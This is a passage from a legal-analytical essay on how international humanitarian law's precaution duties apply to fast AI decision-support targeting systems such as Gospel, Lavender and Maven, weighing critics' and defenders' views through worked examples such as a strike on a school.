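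The duty to cancel carries over easily because it applies however the attacker found the target. The argument about choosing another weapon needs an extra step, because a program that recommends targets is not a weapon. But the law requires care in choosing methods of attack as well as weapons. In its April 2025 submission, the ICRC counts AI that influences how forces use their weapons as part of the "method" of warfare. It does so to argue that states must review the legality of such software, but it seems natural to apply the classification to precautions too. If a fast procedure for approving targets is a method, and a slower one would have revealed that the warehouse belonged to a food wholesaler, the attacker cannot use the procedure's speed as an excuse.

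In one way, the argument is stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons, because a force can slow down without changing its aircraft or bombs. It can approve fewer targets a day, or approve the same ones later. But it is harder to prove that reviewers had no chance to intervene. Nobody can step in when an autonomous weapon strikes within a second of detecting something, whereas a reviewer with 600 nominations could have spent an hour on any one of them by neglecting the others. A quota, a queue or an impatient superior took that time away, so an investigator would have to examine how the unit worked as well as what the software did.

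The requirement to monitor and deactivate changes more. Switching off the software does not stop a bomb that is already falling, so people need to be able both to reject a recommendation and to stop the strike that follows from it. The ICRC says users must be able to scrutinise the information independently and disregard the output, and its practical recommendations include tactical patience and cross-checking outputs against other sources. Whether people can stop the strike depends on the weapon and the communications, as it would without AI. The nearest equivalent to self-neutralisation might be an approval that lapses after a few hours unless someone reconfirms it.

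Gisel's recent remarks suggest that he also sees the problems as related. He gave an interview in October 2026 while in New York to deliver the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026). *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) quotes him as saying that forces now create targets faster and more often, and then strike them sooner, which makes him doubt how much human control remains. He added that people trust automated systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers usually are.

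Gault describes Gisel's first red line as any AI support system that removes the human from the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Taken literally, that line permits an officer to approve a target every 20 seconds, because a person is still in the chain. Gisel's worry about how much control remains goes further, and so does the ICRC's warning about rubber stamps. If the officer approves everything, the software, officer and weapon together behave much like an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition would probably not cover them, because a person intervened before the strike. But automatic approval makes civilians no safer, which is a good reason to extend the position paper's reasoning on precautions to decision support.

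### Whether anyone can know what a slower attack would have allowed

A commander might object that the ICRC wants them to compare the attack they ordered with one that never happened. They would have to guess whether a drone operator would have noticed the children if the bomb had taken ten minutes longer, and whether the rocket launcher would have driven away in that time and fired on a town. Nobody can run an attack twice to find out, and after a tragedy it is always possible to imagine a slower method that might have prevented it. A rule that depends on such guesses could lead investigators to condemn every attack that went wrong, or none if they always gave the commander the benefit of the doubt.

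The best reply is that the rule concerns the options available at the time, and commanders can know a good deal about those. They can find out whether an aircraft with a guided bomb is free, how long it needs to arrive, how late the crew can divert the bomb and whether the target is likely to move. Armed forces already make such comparisons when they choose a smaller bomb to protect people nearby. Proportionality also requires them to forecast deaths and military advantage. A commander who chooses sensibly on the available information does not break the rule even if the choice turns out badly.

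Experience can improve these forecasts. The ICRC recommends that forces review attacks in which they used decision-support systems, and they could do the same for weapons. Suppose a force's records show that crews diverted the bomb in 12 of 400 strikes because civilians had appeared. A planner who switches to a weapon that nobody can stop, and uses it in similar places, should then expect about three in every hundred strikes to go ahead when a crew would have called them off. The planner can't tell which three, but can choose between the weapons without knowing. The figure would be misleading for other places. Forces probably use bombs that they can divert mostly where they expect civilians, so it would overstate the danger in an empty desert.

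For decision support, the comparison is easier to test. A force could take a hundred nominations that reviewers approved in a hurry, give a second team two hours for each, and count how many the second team rejects. This would give a rough measure of how much haste affects reviewers' decisions, without requiring a staged battle. The force would have to be willing to run the test and act on a bad result. The ICRC wants forces to have a procedure for suspending a system when reviews reveal such problems.

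This reply is more useful for planning than for assigning blame. A court examining a single strike would still have to decide whether a slower option was practicable that day, and the attacker would hold most of the relevant records. The ICRC also doesn't specify how much delay, or how much extra danger to its own soldiers, an attacker must accept to keep the ability to cancel, so a commander could agree with the whole argument and still conclude that waiting an hour was unreasonable.

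## The view that fast AI-assisted targeting can be lawful and spare civilians

Defenders of AI-assisted targeting apply the same rules as the ICRC, but they expect fast software to make those rules easier to follow. They would say that an analyst who has the whole file on the warehouse within a minute is more likely to discover the food wholesaler than one who spends all morning looking for the file. They add that waiting can also kill people, and that armed forces bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI.

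Michael Schmitt, a law professor who works with the US military academy at West Point, gives one of the fullest legal defences of this view in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2024). He discusses Israel's Gospel system, which suggests buildings and other objects that might be military objectives, and its Lavender system, which gathers information on people who might belong to Hamas or another armed group. He has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses either system and relies on press reports, the Israeli military's explanations and conversations with targeting experts. His defence therefore holds only if soldiers use the systems roughly as the military says they do.

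### What officials say people still decide

The Israeli military says it uses AI only for the early intelligence work. Gospel combines data that analysts have already entered and suggests a building. An analyst checks the suggestion against a written procedure and may reject it. If the analyst accepts it, at least one more senior intelligence officer reviews the conclusion, and a planning cell that includes legal advisers decides whether and how to attack. Gospel does not estimate civilian harm, so the planners have to assess proportionality themselves.

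The military also denies that Lavender produces a list of people to kill. It says Lavender is a database that analysts consult, for example to retrieve everything the military holds on someone whose phone turned up in an intercepted call about a rocket attack. But sources quoted by *+972* said officers treated the software's output almost as if it were a human decision.

American commanders describe a similar division of labour. On 11 March 2026, twelve days into the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command ran the campaign, said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when. He added that AI tools could cut processes that used to take hours or even days to seconds, and that his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). A Central Command spokesman,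 quoted in the Jewish World Review, said that the tools do not make targeting decisions and that leaders select targets through a rigorous legal process. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots replied that such software leaves only a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out.

David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, says AI may support the kill chain but must not control it. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, he says the key issue is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

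Most critics of speed would accept that a person gives the final approval, but they doubt that this person is able to refuse. Cooper's statement doesn't resolve that doubt, because he didn't specify which processes now take seconds. Staff could harmlessly find old photographs of a building in seconds, but it would be alarming if they also decided in seconds whether to bomb it.

### Whether the saved time goes to review

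The most attractive argument for fast software is that it does the searching and leaves people more time to think. Schmitt writes that Gospel and Lavender free up time to assess a person or object more thoroughly. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. The Maven Smart System is the best-known American decision-support system for targeting. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that twenty people in an American army corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect similar software for planning air operations to free staff for work that needs human judgement.

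How much time is left for judgement depends on the number of nominations:

time for judgement = review time − time spent gathering information

The twelve reviewers in the earlier example had two hours for each of sixty nominations a day. Suppose they spent 100 minutes gathering information and 20 minutes judging it, and new software cuts the gathering to ten minutes.

| Situation | Nominations a day | Review time | Gathering | Judgement |
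|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 60 | 120 min | 100 min | 20 min |
| With the software | 60 | 120 min | 10 min | 110 min |
| With the software | 120 | 60 min | 10 min | 50 min |
| With the software | 240 | 30 min | 10 min | 20 min |
| With the software | 600 | 12 min | 10 min | 2 min |

This force could quadruple its nominations without leaving reviewers less time for judgement than they started with. So the defenders are right that a shorter review can be just as careful, and that a rise in strikes doesn't prove that checking got worse. But someone has to keep nominations within that limit, and reviewers have to spend the spare minutes on checking.

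Critics reply that commanders tend to use the saved time for more strikes, and officials' descriptions of AI's benefits support this. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Cooper called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Military officials often call the gain "decision advantage", which Nadibaidze and colleagues trace to the aim of processing information quickly to act first. That aim gives officers little reason to spend the saved time checking targets again.

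The comparison between twenty people and 2,000 also suggests a saving in staff rather than longer reviews. If twenty people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each target gets a hundredth of the human working time. Unless judgement took up less than one per cent of the work in 2003, people must now judge faster or judge less. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that leaders may underestimate the people and time that difficult judgements still need. They also fear that officers will cross-check less, assuming the software has already done it.

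American policy adds to this pressure. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to report every month on how quickly seven leading projects put AI into use and how long their operational cycles take. One project is developing AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where obstacles to rapid fielding must be removed.

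Hegseth reasons that military AI is a race, so a country that adopts it slowly will be weaker in the next war. Most of the strategy is about how fast the department obtains and fields software, and he does not tell anyone to spend less time checking a target. He also does not define "imperfect alignment", which presumably covers software that does not do quite what its users intend. Still, the public part of the strategy includes no measure of review time or civilian harm. A project leader who shortened the cycle by cutting an hour of checking would look successful on the figures Hegseth asked for.

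In 2021, General John Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, predicted that chances to gather people around a map and discuss the legality of an action would be "few and far between", Breaking Defense reported. He asked how the army would solve this problem but offered no answer.

Defenders could reply that a force that hits more lawful targets sooner may win sooner, and that a shorter war may kill fewer civilians. That may be true of some wars, but it is a different argument from the one about deliberation, and a force cannot use the same hour to review one target and find the next.

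### Seeing civilians sooner

Software can update a target's file faster than analysts can, which Schmitt thinks makes a force less likely to rely on "stale" data. If a drone films families carrying bedding into the warehouse at dusk, and the system adds this to the file at once, the commander has all evening to call off a strike planned for midnight. More detailed information also helps, because a planner who knows which part of the building holds the shells may be able to destroy them without bringing down the rest. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that analysts could use AI on satellite images to warn civilians in danger zones so that they can flee.

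Better planning software might also mean that less is wasted when a commander cancels an attack. American air planners fix their list of targets 36 hours before the aircraft fly. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, adding a target after that means moving aircraft from other missions and reworking much of the plan, which software could do quickly. They are writing about adding targets, but the same software could find another mission for a crew whose attack the commander had just cancelled.

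AI-assisted targeting can spare a family only if a camera is pointing at their building. Gospel scans data that people have already collected, so it can't detect a family that nobody has filmed. Suppose a force's drones can photograph 24 buildings an hour. With 24 approved targets, each building is photographed once an hour, and a family that moves in at a random moment goes unseen for half an hour on average. With 240 approved targets and the same drones, each building is photographed once every ten hours, and the average rises to five hours. So a force that uses its software to approve more targets may have older information about each of them.

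The system also has to recognise civilians as civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave. It may misidentify a disabled civilian because its training data included few people who move like him. If the officer reading the output makes the same assumptions about how civilians look, he probably won't notice the mistake. More frequent updates would then give the officer more reasons to attack the man.

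Critics can therefore accept that up-to-date information is valuable and still doubt that it will lead commanders to cancel more attacks, especially if a commander already has forty other warnings to read.

### What waiting costs

Defenders have their strongest case when the target is enemy artillery. Megan Ezekannagha, a law student and field artillery captain in the Texas Army National Guard, writes about counterfire, the practice of locating enemy guns and firing back, in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). An enemy gun is clearly a military objective, and while it survives it can keep shelling soldiers or a town. It can also drive away soon after firing. If it fired from a residential street, shells may destroy it if they arrive after two minutes but hit only the street if they arrive after twenty.

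Slow targeting can also leave an attacker's own troops exposed. At least seven American service members died in the first days of the war with Iran, some of them in an Iranian drone attack in Kuwait. On 10 March, General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, told reporters that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent since the war began and missile attacks by 90 per cent, DefenseScoop reported. If quick strikes on launchers caused even part of that fall, they probably saved lives. The figures don't show how much of the fall the strikes caused, since Iran may also have been running short of missiles or saving them.

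This argument justifies skipping or shortening a check only if the target is likely to move or fire in the meantime and the check is delaying the attack. A force that loses ten minutes because two computer systems cannot exchange data should fix the systems before it cuts the two minutes an officer spends looking for civilians. The argument gives no reason to hurry the attack on the warehouse, which will normally still be there tomorrow.

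Ezekannagha makes a similar distinction. She thinks the law allows fewer precautions when a unit is answering enemy fire, if its commander acts in good faith, but calls for more when staff plan an attack in advance. Critics can therefore accept her example. They object when a force handles every target on its list as it would in an artillery duel.

The risk that intelligence will go out of date is a weaker reason to attack quickly than the need to protect exposed troops. A commander whose information about a house is a day old can send a drone to look again instead of attacking before the information gets any older. A second look updates the information and protects anyone who has moved in since yesterday.

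### A standard of care with no minimum number of minutes

IHL sets no minimum time for checking a target. Ezekannagha finds no minimum for precautions beyond what is feasible, and under the US military's law of war manual, which she follows, the time available affects how commanders can apply proportionality. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, explains that lawyers generally judge targeting decisions by what a "reasonable commander" would have done, which gives commanders a lot of discretion.

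On this view, how long a check should take depends on the target. Schmitt observes that soldiers can verify a rocket launcher very quickly but need far more effort to establish whether someone who isn't currently fighting has lost a civilian's protection. He thinks critics take the reports of 20-second checks on Lavender's output out of context, because that check is only one in a series. Judging the whole process would require knowing how the output came about and what happened afterwards.

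That reply is fair as long as the other steps are real and reasonably independent. If four people check a nomination in turn, and each catches half the errors that reach them, about 6 per cent of errors get through. If the last three assume the first has checked properly, half get through, even though all four have signed the file. Schmitt himself finds it "especially troubling" that some analysts reportedly accept whatever the systems produce.

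Even without a fixed minimum time, a review can be too short. If a case requires the reviewer to consult a second source that takes ten minutes to reach, a 20-second review is not enough.

The defenders' reasoning implies a stricter legal standard in one respect. Schmitt thinks it is at least arguable that a force would sometimes breach its duty to take feasible precautions by not using systems like Gospel. Ezekannagha similarly writes that better information raises what the law expects of commanders. If software can show within a minute whether anyone sleeps in a warehouse, a commander who doesn't check has less excuse than one who would have needed a day to find out.

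Ezekannagha also wants units to check their databases regularly, train staff to recognise faulty inputs and let operators edit the orders the software proposes. Much like the critics, she argues that if operators can't change or override those orders, the system is effectively making the legal judgement even though a person formally authorises the attack.

### Whether Article 57 requires a human being

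Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He writes about autonomous weapons, but his argument would also matter for decision support. If a machine may lawfully do the whole analysis, a very brief human approval does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

Jensen argues that the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57 establishes who is responsible, in response to the objection that it seems to refer to people. When states negotiated the Protocol, several delegations worried that the phrase would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and most delegations wanted it to cover every level of command. Jensen concludes that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is among those who plan or decide, so people remain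 accountable even if the machine selects the target.

He also points out that people who carry out attacks already rely heavily on others and on machines. In an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, an F-16 pilot has to bomb an enemy position that he can't see because of bad weather. A targeting team has reviewed the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot collects no intelligence and does no legal analysis. Ekelhof uses the case to show that many people share control over an attack.

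Jensen finds no agreement among states that a human must select targets. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said that human control can be a useful way to obey the law but should not be an end in itself. Jensen would therefore ask for the "best application possible" of the law, even where a machine can apply it better than any human.

This argument works in practice only if a machine can do the entire analysis well, including judging proportionality. Jensen also says that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack when new evidence arrives, whether from outside or from its own sensors. He accepts that machines in 2020 lacked humanlike judgement, and he relies on legal reviews of new weapons to keep unsuitable ones out of use. States would have to repeat those reviews as the systems learn.

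Critics doubt that anyone can specify the analysis precisely enough. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quoted by Jensen, points out that a system needs exact labels to learn from, but terms such as "excessive" may be deliberately vague so that people can judge each case in context. Vestner expects AI to make the law more precise, because programmers have to turn qualitative judgements into numbers. Greipl fears that legal reasoning will then drift towards optimisation and speed without users noticing.

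Jensen argues persuasively that people can meet a legal duty with the help of machines, as commanders have done since the invention of radar. It is less clear that they can let machines weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Radar shows a commander where an aircraft is, but the commander still judges the value of shooting it down.

Even if Jensen is right about Article 57, Gospel can be defended only if people really review the targets it suggests. The Israeli military itself says Gospel does not assess civilian harm. If the people at the later stages don't assess it either, nobody has carried out the analysis that Jensen says the law prescribes.

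### Mistakes people make without AI

People also make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Schmitt believes that overlooked or misrouted intelligence can contribute significantly to targeting errors, and software that searches every available file is well suited to finding what a tired analyst missed. Jensen cites the lawyer Charles Trumbull's argument that machines do not become frightened or angry, and do not seek revenge after seeing friends die.

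Schmitt also thinks people will defer blindly to the software less often than critics expect. In his experience, people in combat often trust their own instincts more than a machine, and commanders dislike giving up control. They may even ignore good advice from the software, which can also endanger civilians. Experiments could measure how often people defer to such advice under time pressure.

The right comparison is between a staff using the software, at the pace its commander actually sets, and the same staff working without it. With the software, the staff must carry out fewer unlawful attacks in total, not just make errors at a lower rate. It is not enough for the software to recognise an ammunition store better than an average analyst does.

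Decision support also leaves human weaknesses in place, because the officer who acts on the software's suggestion can still be exhausted or want revenge. Greipl adds that people and software influence each other, because developers build their own assumptions into a system and its output then affects how officers see a case. Schmitt acknowledges that Gospel and Lavender narrow the information that reaches an analyst, but he considers this an advantage because they remove what appears irrelevant. However, a program that searches for ammunition may treat a food wholesaler's invoices as irrelevant, even though those invoices would have saved the warehouse.

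An analyst who misreads a photograph usually gets one building wrong, and a colleague may read the next one correctly, but a program that treats night deliveries as a sign of ammunition will misjudge every wholesaler that receives them. Engineers can fix the program by changing one rule, which is easier than retraining hundreds of analysts, but only after someone has had time to notice the pattern of errors.

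## Whether lack of time excuses a missed check or a missed cancellation

Defenders and critics agree that Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, but they disagree about how much it still requires of people who have run out of time. The answer depends partly on who caused the shortage of time.

Suppose an air force opens an offensive with a list of 240 buildings, and its headquarters approves 60 strikes an hour. One target is an office block. The newest pictures on file are nine days old and show an enemy command post there, but the soldiers have since left and a school has moved in. At 10.57 a drone unit sends headquarters a message about the school. A bomb is due to hit the building at 11.00, and the crew can steer it away until 20 seconds before impact. The two officers who watch the inbox also approve strikes. They approve three more before 11.00 and open the message at 11.09.

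Headquarters had 160 seconds to stop the attack. Reading the message, deciding and calling the crew would have taken about 90.

### Whether a chosen pace counts as a circumstance

The usual definition of "feasible" refers to all the circumstances at the time, which leaves open whether the attacker's own pace is one of them. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) collects the factors that lawyers consider. The British military manual's list includes the urgency of the situation, the available weapons and the risk to the attacker's own troops. Some writers add the time available for the decision and the number of staff who can deal with the information. None of these factors distinguishes a shortage of time or staff that the enemy caused from one that the attacker chose.

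Human Rights Watch considers that difference decisive. It accepts that feasibility depends on operational constraints, but argues that an attacker should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" it then offers as an excuse. It cites no court ruling to this effect. A good reason to accept the principle anyway is that a force could otherwise reduce its legal duties by hurrying. The air force in the example would then owe less care at a hundred strikes an hour than at sixty.

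On the opposite reading, a pace chosen for military reasons is itself a military consideration. The air force may want to hit all 240 buildings in one morning because the enemy's commanders will scatter once the first bombs fall. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, partly supports this reading by counting slower operations and fewer reviewed targets as military disadvantages. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs those disadvantages. The pace must therefore be weighed against the benefit to civilians, and does not by itself excuse a missed precaution. Wolf also requires every attack to meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality, however great the military disadvantages of the precautions.

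Britain's position has moved in the same direction. Quéguiner recounts that when states were signing the Protocol, the British delegation interpreted "feasible" in light of all circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. That seemed to let military interests override humanitarian ones, and Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified. The United States objects to the word "feasible". It prefers "all practicable precautions" and judges commanders by what was reasonable. Sassòli and Quintin think "feasible" demands more than "reasonable" does. The choice of word would hardly matter for the school, since having somebody read the inbox was both practicable and reasonable.

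A rule that self-imposed time pressure never counts as an excuse would go too far if taken literally, because most attackers choose when to attack. An army that attacks at dawn for surprise has chosen to hurry. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. They give a warning of nuclear attack as an example of inherent scarcity, because missiles typically arrive less than 30 minutes after launch and the side under attack cannot change that. Even then, they doubt that AI would save much time, because officers would still have to check whether the software's warning was right. Scarcity is induced when superiors press reviewers to keep up with the software, as press reports say happened in Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues object to what this pressure does to human checking, but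 they do not think a faster pace is unlawful in itself.

Both kinds of scarcity occur in the school example. Once the crew had released the bomb, nobody could slow its fall. But the message went unread because headquarters had given two officers two jobs, an assignment it could have changed the day before.

The most sensible way to apply "at the time" is therefore to assess each decision as of the moment someone made it. The commander who settled on sixty strikes an hour did so in advance, with time to consider how the pace would affect the checks. The list takes four hours at that rate and eight at thirty an hour. Suppose the force would mistakenly bomb six civilian buildings on the faster schedule and two on the slower one. The slower schedule would then take four more hours and spare four buildings. If twenty of the targets are headquarters whose staff will flee, the force can hit those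 in the first twenty minutes and slow down for the rest. It could also keep the original pace and assign a third officer to the inbox, which would have almost no downside.

On these facts, Human Rights Watch and Wolf would probably both find that the commander had missed a feasible precaution. They are more likely to differ if every target would be gone by the end of the morning and no extra staff were available. Wolf would then give real weight to the speed, while Human Rights Watch would still hold the commander responsible for choosing it.

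Attackers have some duty to check a target even when the enemy's actions limit the time available. Quéguiner accepts that a target which appears suddenly calls for a quicker analysis, using criteria that staff have prepared beforehand, but insists that this analysis must still allow practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's finding that American estimates of civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance but much less well for sudden ones, where the bombing was often disproportionate.

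Lack of time may also excuse a commander from making another check and still not entitle him to attack. If the information he has does not convince him that the target is military, he has to get more or hold fire. Sassòli and Quintin report that aircrews in the first year of the Second World War, and later in Vietnam, had orders to bring their bombs home if they could not positively identify the target. Under such orders, the attack does not happen if time runs out before the target is identified. In the office-block case, by contrast, an approval based on nine-day-old pictures took effect because nobody objected within a minute.

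### A warning that nobody has read

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises only once a problem "becomes apparent". Sassòli and Quintin read this phrase as covering only an attacker who becomes fully aware that the attack is unlawful. They place carelessness under the separate duty to verify the target.

The drafting history supports them. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Brazil wanted to replace "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive". Other delegates explained that "apparent" meant the same as "evident", and Brazil concluded that the phrase meant becoming aware or realising. Information can be stored in a computer without anyone being aware of it. On this reading, nobody at headquarters broke the duty to cancel, because at 11.00 only people in the drone unit knew about the school.

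It is more natural to blame the air force for failing to pass the information on than to say that it knew of the problem as an organisation. The clause does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent, so it could be read as covering what the air force knew through the unit that sent the message. But "realising" is something people do, and a large force could not fulfil a duty to act on whatever any part of it had recorded.

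If only awareness mattered, commanders would have a reason to leave messages unopened. Sassòli and Quintin avoid this result by relying on verification, which works well if the staff misread a picture before approving the strike. It works less well if a school moves in after a careful check, because a planner could say that he had verified the target and the facts then changed.

Lawyers have several ways to close that gap. Quéguiner's requirement to update information before an attack covers the nine-day-old pictures. For the period after approval, the duty of constant care is more useful. Quéguiner argues that this duty has legal force of its own and is wider than the other precautions, because it applies to "military operations" and not only to attacks. The ICRC's commentary extends that term to any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, which seems to include running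 a targeting headquarters. The aid organisation Diakonia also holds that parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

Sassòli and Quintin themselves cite a commentary that describes a continuing obligation to give high priority to collecting, evaluating and passing on timely information about targets. They also cite the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about potential targets. A system is not effective if it receives a warning three minutes before impact and delivers it nine minutes after.

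Together these duties require an attacker to keep checking the target, but only as far as is feasible. Nobody has to keep a drone over every building, and watching a target after launch protects the people inside only if someone can still stop the weapon. Some Tomahawk cruise missiles take about 100 minutes to arrive. Sassòli and Quintin say that applying the duty to cancel to such a missile depends on whether its design allows the attacker to abort or divert it. If it does, a force that stops reading reports about the target after launch loses more than an hour and a half in which it could learn of a reason to cancel. If it doesn't, the force has to check the target before it fires. The ICRC's argument for weapons that people can interrupt leads to the same conclusion.

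American aircraft bombed a hospital during the invasion of Grenada in 1983, and the United States said that the pilots could not have identified it as one. If that was true, the pilots had no duty to cancel the attack, because it had not become apparent to them that the target was a hospital. The people who sent them may still have been able to find out.

The officers at headquarters probably did not break the duty to cancel, but the air force probably did break its duties of verification and constant care. It did so before 10.57, by approving a strike based on old pictures and by leaving the inbox to people who had no time to check it. Having only three minutes to cancel the strike would not excuse those earlier failures.

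An officer who deliberately leaves the inbox closed to avoid learning anything inconvenient is harder to classify. Quéguiner discusses a tank driver ordered to fire at a bridge who sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver may not carry on in "wilful blindness", assuming that the planners allowed for the civilians. But the driver has seen the crowd, while an officer who avoids looking is not fully aware of anything. On Sassòli and Quintin's reading, the case against the officer would therefore have to rest on the other duties.

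### Who had to stop the strike

States have disagreed about how far down the ranks the duty to cancel an attack extends. Switzerland made a reservation limiting all the precautions in Article 57(2) to commanders of a battalion or group and above, but later withdrew it. Britain declared on ratification that the duty to cancel binds only people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. Sassòli and Quintin accept the condition of practical possibility as obvious, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. They reject the condition of authority, arguing that anyone who knows an attack is unlawful and is able to stop it must do so, whatever their rank.

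At 10.57 no single person both knew about the school and could divert the bomb. The bomber's crew could steer the bomb away but did not know the school was there. If they had seen children in the yard, they would have had to act, as aircrew must when they notice a red cross or similar emblem on their target. Quéguiner says aircrew in that position must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation, and may not continue without it. The drone unit knew about the school but could not reach the crew. It did what it could by sending the message, although a telephone call might have been better.

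The approving officers are the obvious people to blame, because they had authority over the strike and access to the message. Each had to approve a strike every two minutes while watching an inbox. Approving a target on nine-day-old pictures may have been unreasonable, but by 10.57 neither officer could read messages without neglecting other approvals. They could, however, have told their superior that the job was impossible, or stopped approving strikes until they had caught up.

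Quéguiner writes that each link in the chain of decisions creates its own level of liability. Intelligence services are responsible if they supply unreliable information, and planners are responsible if they receive good information but decide badly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. The planner who put the block on the list would have to explain why they didn't ask for new pictures.

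The commander had the most control over the outcome because he set the pace and allocated the staff. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches by the forces under them and, where necessary, to suppress and report breaches. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior who failed to take all feasible measures within his power against it, if he knew of the breach or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. If a log on the commander's desk showed that urgent messages were waiting twelve minutes, he had such information.

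Article 86 does not easily apply if every subordinate did his best, because it concerns a superior's responsibility for someone else's breach. But the commander can be at fault even if no subordinate is. By setting the pace, he was among those who "plan or decide upon an attack", so he himself had a duty to verify the targets. He also had a duty to set up a working intelligence system.

Woodcock and Dorsey apply a similar test to the real strike on the school in Minab. They argue that if analysts had warned that the target database was out of date, commanders should have known it might list a school as a military target.

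A state can be responsible for a missed check or cancellation without anyone being guilty of a war crime. States are responsible for the acts of their armed forces, and according to Quéguiner this includes negligence but not mistakes made despite all feasible precautions. The state in the example would probably be responsible for bombing the school and could owe compensation. Criminal guilt requires more. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentional attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and attacks launched knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. It contains no separate crime of failing to take precautions. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not.

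Amoroso and colleagues think statistics can supply some of the missing knowledge. Commenting on reports that an Israeli system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, they argue that a force which uses it anyway accepts that it is virtually certain to attack people it is not allowed to attack. In their view, this makes the state responsible, and individuals criminally responsible insofar as the conduct amounts to a war crime.

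The argument is stronger for the state than for individuals. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a force that carries out 240 strikes has about a 91 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrong target. If near-certainty of some mistake were enough for guilt, almost anyone who ordered a large air campaign would be a criminal, however careful the staff. Guilt must also depend on the size of the error rate and what the commander could have done about it. At 10 per cent, he should expect 24 wrong strikes. Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often a system wrongly labels civilians as targets. He thinks that using a system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if this error rate is extremely high and the operators do not correct it.

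A good record doesn't excuse a particular failure either. The committee that reviewed the 1999 bombing wrote that if precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures did not necessarily mean the precautions were generally inadequate. Quéguiner accepts this but adds that investigators must still examine the individual incident. An air force that handled 239 targets properly would still have to explain the strike on the school.

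### Harm that was avoidable but not excessive

The strike on the school was unlawful in a simple sense, because the building was no longer a military objective. Suppose instead that the enemy still uses the office block as a command post, and the school is next door. The blast may injure a few people in the school yard, but the command post is so important that this harm would not be excessive. However, lessons end at two o'clock and the command post will still be there at three, so the attacker could wait until the school has emptied and still hit the command post.

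The attack satisfies proportionality, but bombing at eleven is probably unlawful. Minimising civilian harm is enough only when attackers cannot avoid it altogether, and here they could avoid it by waiting four hours. Sassòli and Quintin discuss a midday attack in 1999 that killed civilians at a bridge in the Serbian town of Varvarin. Human Rights Watch reported that pilots were afterwards instructed not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays. It found no evidence that attacking in daylight had been critical to destroying the target. Sassòli and Quintin conclude that, if those facts are right, the force should have attacked such bridges at night.

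Quéguiner argues that states do not have to buy the most precise weapons, but must use the ones they have where that is practically possible. Some lawyers think the law requires less. One he quotes argued after the 1991 Gulf War that attackers need not use their most discriminating weapons, as long as they respect proportionality. Quéguiner rejects this because it would give the duty to choose less harmful means almost no effect. The same reasoning applies to time, so a force with four hours to spare cannot defend avoidable injuries merely by showing that they were not excessive.

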